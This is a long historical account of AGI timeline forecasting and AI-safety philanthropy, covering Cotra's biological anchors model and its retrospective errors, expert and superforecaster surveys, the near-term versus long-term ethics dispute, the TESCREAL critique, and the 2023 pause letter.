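Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money mattered little to OpenAI, its gain must have been the approval of a donor known for its concern about AI risk. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* remembers the offer as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy could have declined without consequences. That recollection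 makes it less likely that OpenAI was selling a seat because it needed the money, but it doesn't contradict Hoffman's point about approval. According to another comment in the discussion, it is hard to establish what difference any one board member makes. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Dario and Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic, and later joined Anthropic himself.

### From the brain to a date

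Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to make the forecast more rigorous with a model whose assumptions readers could inspect and change. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer would be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative model. She measured computing power in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP.

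Nobody knew how many FLOP a transformative model would need, so Cotra took six estimates from biology and gave each a probability. The weights in the table are hers, and the typical requirements come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of her forecasting model.

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
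| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-sized network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from months or years at a time | 10^37 | 15% |
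| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | | 10% |

To calculate the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was roughly as complex as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs about 10^4 operations per second. Multiplying that rate by 10^21 such animals alive at any time and by roughly 10^16 seconds gives a total of 10^41 operations.

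The lifetime anchor assumes that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, which adds up to about 10^24 over the billion or so seconds in 32 years of growing up. Cotra raised this estimate about a thousandfold because what engineers build is usually less efficient than its counterpart in nature. She also ruled out any requirement below 10^23 and reduced the odds of anything up to 10^27, because some company would already have trained such a model if so little computing were enough. This last step raised the lifetime figure to 10^28.

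The three horizon anchors make up most of the forecast. They assume a model that performs 10^16 operations for each second of experience and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models need more training examples, and Cotra had the number of examples grow with roughly the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. The requirement is then

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

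The middle term, the "effective horizon length", is how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change has made it better. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but may take months for one that plans a research project. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much compute. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

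She then estimated how much computing a developer could afford in each later year. Epoch AI sets out the three trends she used:

- The price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, until it is a million times lower.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

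The model calculated the chance of transformative AI by a given year by adding up the weights of the training requirements that a developer could afford by then. The chance was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reached 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. If training needed more computation than the evolution anchor, the model assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

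The arithmetic in Cotra's model is explicit, but she chose the weights by judgement. She gave an 80% chance that the compute implied by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and could see how someone else might say one in three. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky defended the model as the biggest "non-trust-based input" into his own timelines. He valued it for setting rough limits on the date and did not think it could identify a particular year.

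Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She changed her forecast because AI had progressed faster than she expected, she had come to think that short-horizon training might go further, and she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. Because she lowered the bar, part of the ten-year shift reflects a different question rather than new evidence about AI.

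### What went wrong with the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's method as soon as he read it. He thought biology was a poor guide to what machines would need, because researchers would probably find a new approach that used computing power differently. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, people had three decades to discover something better, so he expected AGI sooner than Cotra did.

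Others accepted the general approach but objected to how Cotra carried it out. David Roodman, in a 2020 review described in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, mainly criticised her "ecumenical" way of combining several hypotheses. A blogger called Nostalgebraist argued that the result depended almost entirely on computing continuing to get cheaper. *Bio Anchors* discusses a more suspicious objection, based on the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always seem to predict human-level AI about 30 years ahead. Cotra's 2020 report gave 2052. The coincidence is a reason to check whether she chose uncertain inputs to reach a respectable answer, but it is not evidence against any particular input.

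Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog, compares the model's inputs with six years of data and concludes that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing but seriously wrong about algorithms. She expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's data suggest that it has roughly tripled each year. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which had needed half as much computing every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she doubted that progress on such a narrow task would carry over to a transformative model. Even the study's rate, though, would have meant a gain of only about 70% a year. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task, since researchers had already made the easy improvements in image recognition. Cotra had warned that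 she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

Together, these errors led Cotra to expect "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by its efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. The medium-horizon anchor requires some 300 billion times as much computing as GPT-3 did. Growth on that scale would take about 21 years at Cotra's rate, until 2041, and about 11 years at the higher rate, until 2031. Her full model gave a later date because growth slows in later decades and some of the anchors need far more computing. The choice of anchors mattered less than the early critics supposed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and the estimates barely change if only the medium one is kept.

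Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model allowed for AI that speeds up AI research and gave a date of 2043. John Crox later put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030. The 13-year difference shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs. The anchors themselves can't yet be checked, because nobody has trained a transformative model to compare them with.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, had pointed out a more general fault in the original model, which treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single known number and so made the final forecast look more certain than it was. A donor who took the 8% chance of AGI by 2030 as the whole risk of early AGI would have set aside too little money for that case.

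More recent forecasts are even earlier, although they concern different milestones. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines that milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Cotra's 2020 report defined transformative AI by something like a tenfold rise in world economic growth, so both dates could be right. Cotra now works at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her January 2026 forecasts about software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

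### Paying other people to disagree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provided a check from people less attached to the subject. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters with a record of accuracy on shorter-term questions made predictions about threats to humanity. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The table shows median answers reported by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

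| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of an "advanced AI" system | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Chance by 2070 of AI that can fully replace human labour, or has comparable effects (later survey) | 13% | 25% |
| Chance by 2070 of a year with economic growth above 15% (later survey) | 3.8% | 16% |

The advanced system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. Superforecasters gave a later date than the experts and lower probabilities on the other three questions. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament, and they still disagreed after months of argument. Both thought explosive growth less likely than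 machines that could replace workers, so some participants evidently expected AGI without the economic upheaval in Open Philanthropy's definition.

At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only nine of those experts specialised in AI. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. 80,000 Hours adds that the superforecasters' predictions about growth in training compute have already proved wrong. When the organisers put those predictions into Cotra's model, it gave a 20% chance of enough computing power by 2050, compared with about 47% on her own inputs. The superforecasters may therefore have been sceptical of early dates partly because they underestimated how much companies would spend.

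Donors paid for much of this work. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists the Forecasting Research Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus among its grantees. The superforecasters put advanced AI 20 years later than Cotra's revised median for transformative AI, so the funding is less worrying than it would be if the grantees had simply repeated the donor's dates.

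Some donors offered prizes for arguments against their own forecasts. In September 2022 the Future Fund, which distributed money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for AGI and promised prizes for essays that changed them substantially. FTX collapsed two months later. Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI in 2023. Such contests can bring in critics whom a foundation would not have hired, though the foundation still judges their arguments.

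### Donors who do not need a date

Foundations concerned with present harms justify their grants without relying on a date for AGI. A court that uses a biased program to assess defendants harms people whether AGI is five years away or impossible. In 2017 the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network and other donors started the Ethics and Governance of AI fund, which supported research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on subjects such as criminal justice and the quality of news. In 2025 ten foundations, among them MacArthur and Ford, formed Humanity AI, a coalition whose priorities include democracy, education and work.

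Open Philanthropy had considered such problems and ranked them lower. Karnofsky thought that job losses would probably develop gradually enough for people to respond, were unlikely to become a global catastrophe, and already received more attention than accidents or misuse. Someone who doubts that AGI is coming could reject this reasoning, because it gives the most weight to an event that may never happen. But the two approaches overlap in practice. Karnofsky suggested that work on surveillance and drones could prepare people for later, more dangerous systems.

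The difference is clearest in what each side funds. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* offers support for technical research to prevent accidents and for policy work that prepares society for major advances in AI. One of Open Philanthropy's early grants helped establish a university centre around the alignment researcher Stuart Russell. Humanity AI wants workers, teachers, artists and voters to have more say over systems that companies are already selling. A foundation of this kind might support strict rules for AI in hiring but take no view on whether to pause the training of larger models.

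### Money from the laboratories

By 2026 several donors who wanted to make AI safer had made money from AI companies or depended on people who had. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work, also invested in the company. Tallinn is the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a group of advisers recommends grants. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, a page on an unofficial reference site, estimates that the fund has given $141 million since 2019, including $34.33 million in 2025, of which 86% went to AI safety. It lists more than $4 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, including grants for causes other than AI. These figures come from a secondary source and are best treated as estimates.

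Elon Musk provided most of the money for the Future of Life Institute's first research grants in 2015, before he turned his attention to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also contributed. The institute later received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It then organised the 2023 pause letter and a 2025 statement against superintelligence, measures that Karnofsky had not sought in 2016. Donors who took the same danger seriously had thus paid for both a board seat at an AI laboratory and a campaign to stop laboratories from developing more advanced AI.

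The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct financial interest, because most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, an entry in a database for grant seekers, lists a fund for "people-first" AI and cybersecurity grants of $10,000 to $1 million. A charity given shares in Anthropic would have a similar interest. If it keeps the shares, or expects more of them, it will lose money if a pause lowers the company's value. Donors may still support a pause, and some will have given up much of their wealth to pay for safety work. But readers of the charity's policy advice should know where its income comes from.

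### Have donors bought influence?

Critics of Open Philanthropy say that it used its money to bring its view of AI into government. Their main example is a programme that placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, where some worked on AI. Journalists reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the programme. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to distant catastrophes and away from discrimination or market power, and might favour rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

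The donors' defenders reply that AI companies and their investors spend far more on politics. In 2025, for example, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political committee to oppose candidates who wanted strict AI rules. This shows that the donors face opposition, but not that their money had little effect. Karnofsky had chosen AI partly because so few people were working on its risks, which led him to expect the grants to do good. It is also a reason to expect them to bring influence, because a small grant in a neglected field can decide which experts exist when a legislator starts asking questions.

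Open Philanthropy's page on its OpenAI grant openly lists helping to shape policy discussions as one reason to work closely with leading laboratories. It is harder to establish whether it succeeded, because spending totals do not show what officials would have done without advice from funded experts. Better evidence would be a rule that changed after a funded expert took part, and some reason to think nobody else would have proposed the change.

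## University researchers dispute the date and the goal, 2016 to 2022

Open Philanthropy also helped pay for a large survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, as did the Ethics and Governance of AI fund, which supported work on present harms. The respondents expected human-level machines around 2060, about the same date an earlier group had given in 2016. University researchers disagreed far more over whether AGI deserved attention in the meantime, and some came to argue that nobody should try to build it.

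### Two surveys, nearly the same date

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those who answered, 82% worked in academia. The respondents as a group gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined strictly as machines that can do every task rather than most professions.

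In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put a similar question to researchers who had published at the 2018 conferences. Their threshold, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), was lower, requiring machines to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the same survey's policy results, including the last figure in the table.

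| | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Authors contacted | 1,634 | 2,652 |
| Answered | 352 (21%) | 524 (20%), of whom 296 gave usable forecasts |
| 50% date for human-level machines | 2061 | 2060 |
| Median chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 20% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad one, such as extinction | 5% | 2% |
| Want society or the field to give AI safety more priority | 48% | 68% |

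(The policy paper counts 3,030 people contacted in 2019, which would lower the response rate to 17%.)

The 2019 survey asked about an easier milestone, which should have produced an earlier date, so the two dates look more stable than they are. Zhang's team also asked people who had answered in 2016 the original question again. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, though in so small a group the change could be due to chance.

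Forecasts of particular achievements moved the other way. In 2016 respondents expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Thirteen of 18 such dates became earlier, even though the 2019 forecasts were for when someone would have done the task and made it public, and the 2016 forecasts only for when a top laboratory could do it within a year. Researchers evidently expected faster progress on specific tasks without concluding that AGI was closer. Those views are consistent if the date for HLMI depends on the hardest tasks. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's forecasts for the achievements and their date for HLMI, so respondents may not have worked out one from the other.

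The answers about jobs are another reason for caution. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of respondents about occupations, and this group expected full automation of labour in 122 years. They expected machines to be able to take over AI research in 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied, yet the forecast that machines could do every task by 2061 implies that they could do AI research by then too. Someone worried about recursive self-improvement would draw very different conclusions from the two forecasts. Forecasts for HLMI also varied widely by region, with respondents whose first degree was from Asia expecting it in 30 years and those whose degree was from North America in 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

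The last row of the table is evidence on whether people ask for precautions only when they expect HLMI soon. The share who wanted more priority for safety rose by 20 points while the expected date hardly moved. Part of the rise probably comes from a change in wording. The 2016 questionnaire described safety research as aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks and gave existential risk as one example. The 2019 questionnaire described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would oppose. Still, only 12% of the 2016 respondents wanted less safety research, even though the group as a whole thought HLMI was 45 years away.

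### What language researchers thought of AGI, and of each other

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models such as GPT-3. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 480 people who finished it, 327 had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5% of all researchers with that publication record. Nearly three quarters were academics, 58% lived in the United States, and many had found the survey through Twitter.

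Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then predicted how many of their colleagues would agree. The survey deliberately left AGI undefined and told them to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | Close |
| Recent large models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | Close |
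| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 74% | Under 59% |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years | 82% | Under 67% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | Close |

Most respondents (73%) also thought automation could change society this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and 36% thought decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. Nearly a quarter agreed about the potential effects of automation but disagreed that AGI should be a priority.

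The mistaken predictions matter because researchers act on what they believe their colleagues think. A young scientist who doubts that scaling will solve everything may avoid saying so, or may spend much of a paper defending a view that most readers already hold. Academics who disliked the power of private firms had more support than they realised. Even among respondents at those firms, 58% agreed with them. People who think they are in a minority are less likely to organise or ask for rules. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion had made enthusiasm for scale look more common than it was.

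Guessing could explain some of the errors. Respondents chose among five bands, each 20 points wide, and the guesses of people who have no idea will average near 50%. Such an average looks accurate when opinion is split, as it was on AGI, and badly wrong when opinion is lopsided, as it was on scaling. The figures therefore fit researchers who did not know what their colleagues thought at least as well as researchers who shared a false belief about it. This also weakens the survey's claim that researchers knew AGI was controversial.

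### Attention and speculation

In *The New York Times* in 2016, Kate Crawford of Microsoft called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She meant systems that discriminate, including one whose risk scores led to harsher sentences for Black Americans. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists".

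Crawford's complaint is strongest where resources are fixed. A foundation that spends a million dollars on alignment cannot spend the same money on the problem of biased sentencing software, and Open Philanthropy had openly ranked present harms lower. But people can worry about both kinds of problem. When Zhang and colleagues asked which problems companies and governments needed to manage over the next ten years, the top five included bias in criminal justice and the failure of critical AI systems. Futurists were not pushing others out of government discussions at the time, either. According to Baum, many speakers at the White House's 2016 events on AI wanted short-term concerns to come first.

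The AI researcher Andrew Ng objected that the subject was too speculative and compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was too distant to be a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for concern did not assume that superintelligence was imminent. In any case, the 2016 respondents had given HLMI a one-in-ten chance of arriving within nine years.

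*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) presents the quarrel between Etzioni and Bostrom as less about dates than about how important the risk is and whether anyone can usefully work on it now. Ng's remark fits this reading, because he doubted that people could worry about such things *productively*. His doubt was reasonable in 2016, when nobody had a general system to experiment on. One answer was to find problems that already existed on a small scale. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that year by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and others, examined how ordinary learning systems could cause harm their designers did not intend. Amodei thought such problems mattered for both present and future systems, and Baum reports that both factions praised the paper.

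### "Stochastic Parrots"

By 2021 the two sides were increasingly arguing about the same systems. That March, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell asked whether language models could be too big in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team. Google had told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, and she left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation.

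In the paper, Bender and her co-authors objected that training large models uses a great deal of energy, while the people most exposed to climate change are among the least likely to benefit. They argued that the training text, gathered from the web in quantities too large for anyone to document, over-represents dominant groups and repeats their prejudices. They also held that a language model strings words together by statistical patterns, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, so fluent text can mislead them. The paper recommended that researchers weigh energy use and expense before building a model, select and document its data carefully, consider who might be harmed, and pursue methods that do not depend on model size.

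The NLP survey a year later suggests that colleagues accepted the paper's practical complaints more widely than its account of what language models are. Among respondents, 60% thought the carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern, and 72% thought the field was too focused on scale. They were about evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51% saying it could.

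Those who thought models could understand language were also more likely to see recent progress as a step toward AGI. Someone who sides with Bender will doubt that building larger models brings companies closer to AGI, and will see too little benefit to justify the energy use and biased output. But whether models understand language may matter less to the safety debate than this suggests. A program that writes working code for an attack is dangerous even if it doesn't understand the code, and the reasons for documenting training data also apply either way.

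### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru's next argument was about the goal of building AGI. According to TIME, her Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies both the poorly paid workers behind AI products and the beliefs of people who want to build AGI. In 2023 she and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped those beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper appeared in 2024.

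Gebru and Torres trace much of the motivation for AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among AGI's builders, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They say companies then use talk of "safety" and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* also criticises chief executives for promising that utopia will arrive at any moment while asking for trillions of dollars.

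*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan's reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, questions whether the label is informative. People with some connection to the bundle want opposite things. Yudkowsky calls for a ban on advanced AI, Altman is trying to build it, and in 2016 Karnofsky wanted neither a ban nor a race. Belonging to the bundle is therefore a poor guide to the policy a person supports. The origins of an idea also don't settle whether it is true, and a forecast that helps a company raise money may still be right.

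Baum had traced the futurists' ethics to a different source, the principle that all lives count equally. Future lives then count too, and there may be far more of them than present ones. He saw the irony that this principle, which also underlies opposition to racism, can lead people to rank racial bias in today's courts below a catastrophe that may never happen. Gebru and Torres need not accept that ranking, but people can hold it without believing in eugenics.

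These replies weaken their engineering argument less than their historical one. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, and they think a system meant to do everything can't be made safe that way. A company that makes software for reading X-rays can define failure and test for it, but nobody can list every use of an AGI in advance. When developers test for dangerous capabilities, they find only the dangers they thought to test for. Gebru and Bender made related objections to the 2023 pause letter, and in 2025 another group of researchers developed the case against AGI as a research goal.

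### Attempts at a truce

Baum wanted to replace the two factions with "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. He proposed that societalists from both factions cooperate on professional norms, technical research and policy. They would often start with present harms, which get attention more easily, in the hope that the habits and institutions would last until more advanced systems arrived. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also called the divide a mistake. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), they argued that policies and collaborations formed now could shape distant outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could use the forecasting done by those concerned with the long term. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized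 agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons.

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the words "near-term" and "long-term" were causing some of the disagreement, because people used them for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Biased software in use today, for example, might entrench inequality for generations, so a current system could cause a long-term problem. Both camps tended to overlook problems of that sort. Prunkl and Whittlestone still thought dates mattered, because much of the disagreement over whether to worry about advanced AI depended on whether large advances were possible soon.

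These proposals are more useful to people who disagree about what to do first than to people who disagree about whether AGI should exist. OpenAI, given its stated mission, would qualify as societalist under Baum's definition, and so would Gebru. They could agree on better documentation of training data and still want opposite things from the next decade of research.

### What researchers would support

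Both sides could most easily agree on measures for particular systems and uses. In the 2019 survey, 59% of respondents supported reviewing potentially harmful work before publication, and those who cared more about AI safety were more likely to support it. OpenAI had just done something similar, withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2 for eight months because it feared misuse. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began requiring papers to include statements on their social impact, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds. Such reviews could be useful both to authors worried about bias and to those worried about loss of control, but they come too late to affect whether a company trains the model.

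Researchers objected most strongly to work on weapons. In a survey, 58% strongly opposed colleagues' work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their employer took it up. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which analysed images for the US military. Google let the contract lapse, so the employees had stopped a use of AI without needing a forecast of AGI. Of the researchers surveyed, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

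Government control had less support. Only 41% of the NLP respondents wanted governments to regulate the systems their field produced, and many said their answer would depend on the use. None of these surveys asked about a pause in training larger models. Safety researchers mostly wanted more work on alignment while development continued, and "Stochastic Parrots" recommended that scientists choose other projects. The recommendation by Gebru and Torres goes further than either, since researchers who followed it would give up AGI as an aim no matter how far away it was.

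## The pause letter and the first public split, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Language researchers had watched such models improve for years, but now anyone could talk to one. Microsoft built the technology into its search engine within three months of ChatGPT's release, and Google rushed to release a rival.

Some leading researchers sharply shortened their forecasts for when AI would match people. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, had both thought this would take at least several decades. In 2023 each estimated roughly 5 to 20 years. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey that autumn gave a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years earlier than the one a similar group had given in 2022.

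Before the spring of 2023, people who disagreed about AGI argued mostly in papers, on forums and over grants. That spring, a request to pause the training of larger models brought the argument into newspapers and parliaments. People who expected AGI at the same time did not always agree about the request.

### A six-month halt

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter released by the Future of Life Institute in late March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to start immediately, cover all the key companies and be open to outside verification. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce, so that any system that followed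 them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, and legal liability for harm.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names at the start, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The institute began to check signatures after pranksters added some false names early on, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.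 Musk's foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The case for the pause had three main premises: AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, nobody could reliably predict or control them, and competition was pushing companies to build larger ones anyway. The Future of Life Institute assumed that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", but named no year. It also believed that the companies would like a pause and kept going only because their rivals did, so a commitment by all of them would remove that pressure.

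OpenAI had written a month earlier that the most advanced developers might "at some point" need to limit growth in the computing power they used. The signatories quoted this and replied, "That point is now."

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in a training run. But the limit would then have depended on a figure for GPT-4 that OpenAI had not published.

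Six months was also very short. The institute argued that this was an advantage because other countries could not catch up in that time, but it admitted that new rules would take longer. By the formula in the earlier worked example, a six-month delay reduces risk only slightly on any timeline. If safeguards needed ten more years of work, the delay would cut the risk by about two percentage points for someone who expected AGI in eight years, as Metaculus forecasters did that April, and by about one point for someone who expected it in 24. The letter's value therefore depended on whether a short pause would lead to lasting rules.

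### Why people signed

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) is a study by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of why early signatories signed the letter. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The study was a course project and was not peer reviewed, and the people who replied may not be typical of those who signed.

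None of the signatories interviewed was strongly confident that a pause was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed really expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another computer scientist, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

They signed hoping the letter would have other effects. All of them thought companies were developing AI too fast, and many hoped to get the attention of regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed.

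They also had different fears. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, thought nobody should build anything stronger than GPT-4 if it carried even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Vardi was more concerned about fraud, political polarisation and lost jobs, and told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us." Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about how companies treat the people in poorer countries who screen violent content. Perilli wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data but did not want OpenAI to stop its work. These signatories would probably have disagreed about when to end a pause.

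Struckman and Kupiec asked in their questionnaires whether AGI was likely within a lifetime, but not when it would arrive. Some signatories had publicly disagreed about that. In May 2022, ten months before he signed the letter, Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Gary Marcus, a fellow signatory and a psychologist who has long argued that language models are unreliable, offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not arrive by then.

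Connor Leahy, who signed the pause letter, ran Conjecture, a small AI safety laboratory in London. The company surveyed its staff in April 2023 and published the 23 responses the next month (Conjecture, 2023). The median estimate of the chance that people would lose control of AI, causing extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, was 70%. The median rose to 80% when the question also covered deliberate misuse. No respondent gave an estimate below 10% for either question.

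Eighteen people gave a date for AGI, most often 2030 or 2035. The forecast on Metaculus, whose definition they used, was 2031. The staff's dates were therefore close to the public forecast, but they were far more worried about the danger than most AI researchers. The median respondent to the 2019 survey had given an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance. However, Conjecture suspects that the staff anchored their dates to the Metaculus forecast, and people who join a safety company are likely to be unusually worried to begin with.

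### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI could pose profound risks. Gebru and her co-authors objected in a statement on the website of her institute, DAIR (2023). They argued that the danger came from what companies were already doing, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from it. They named three harms: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

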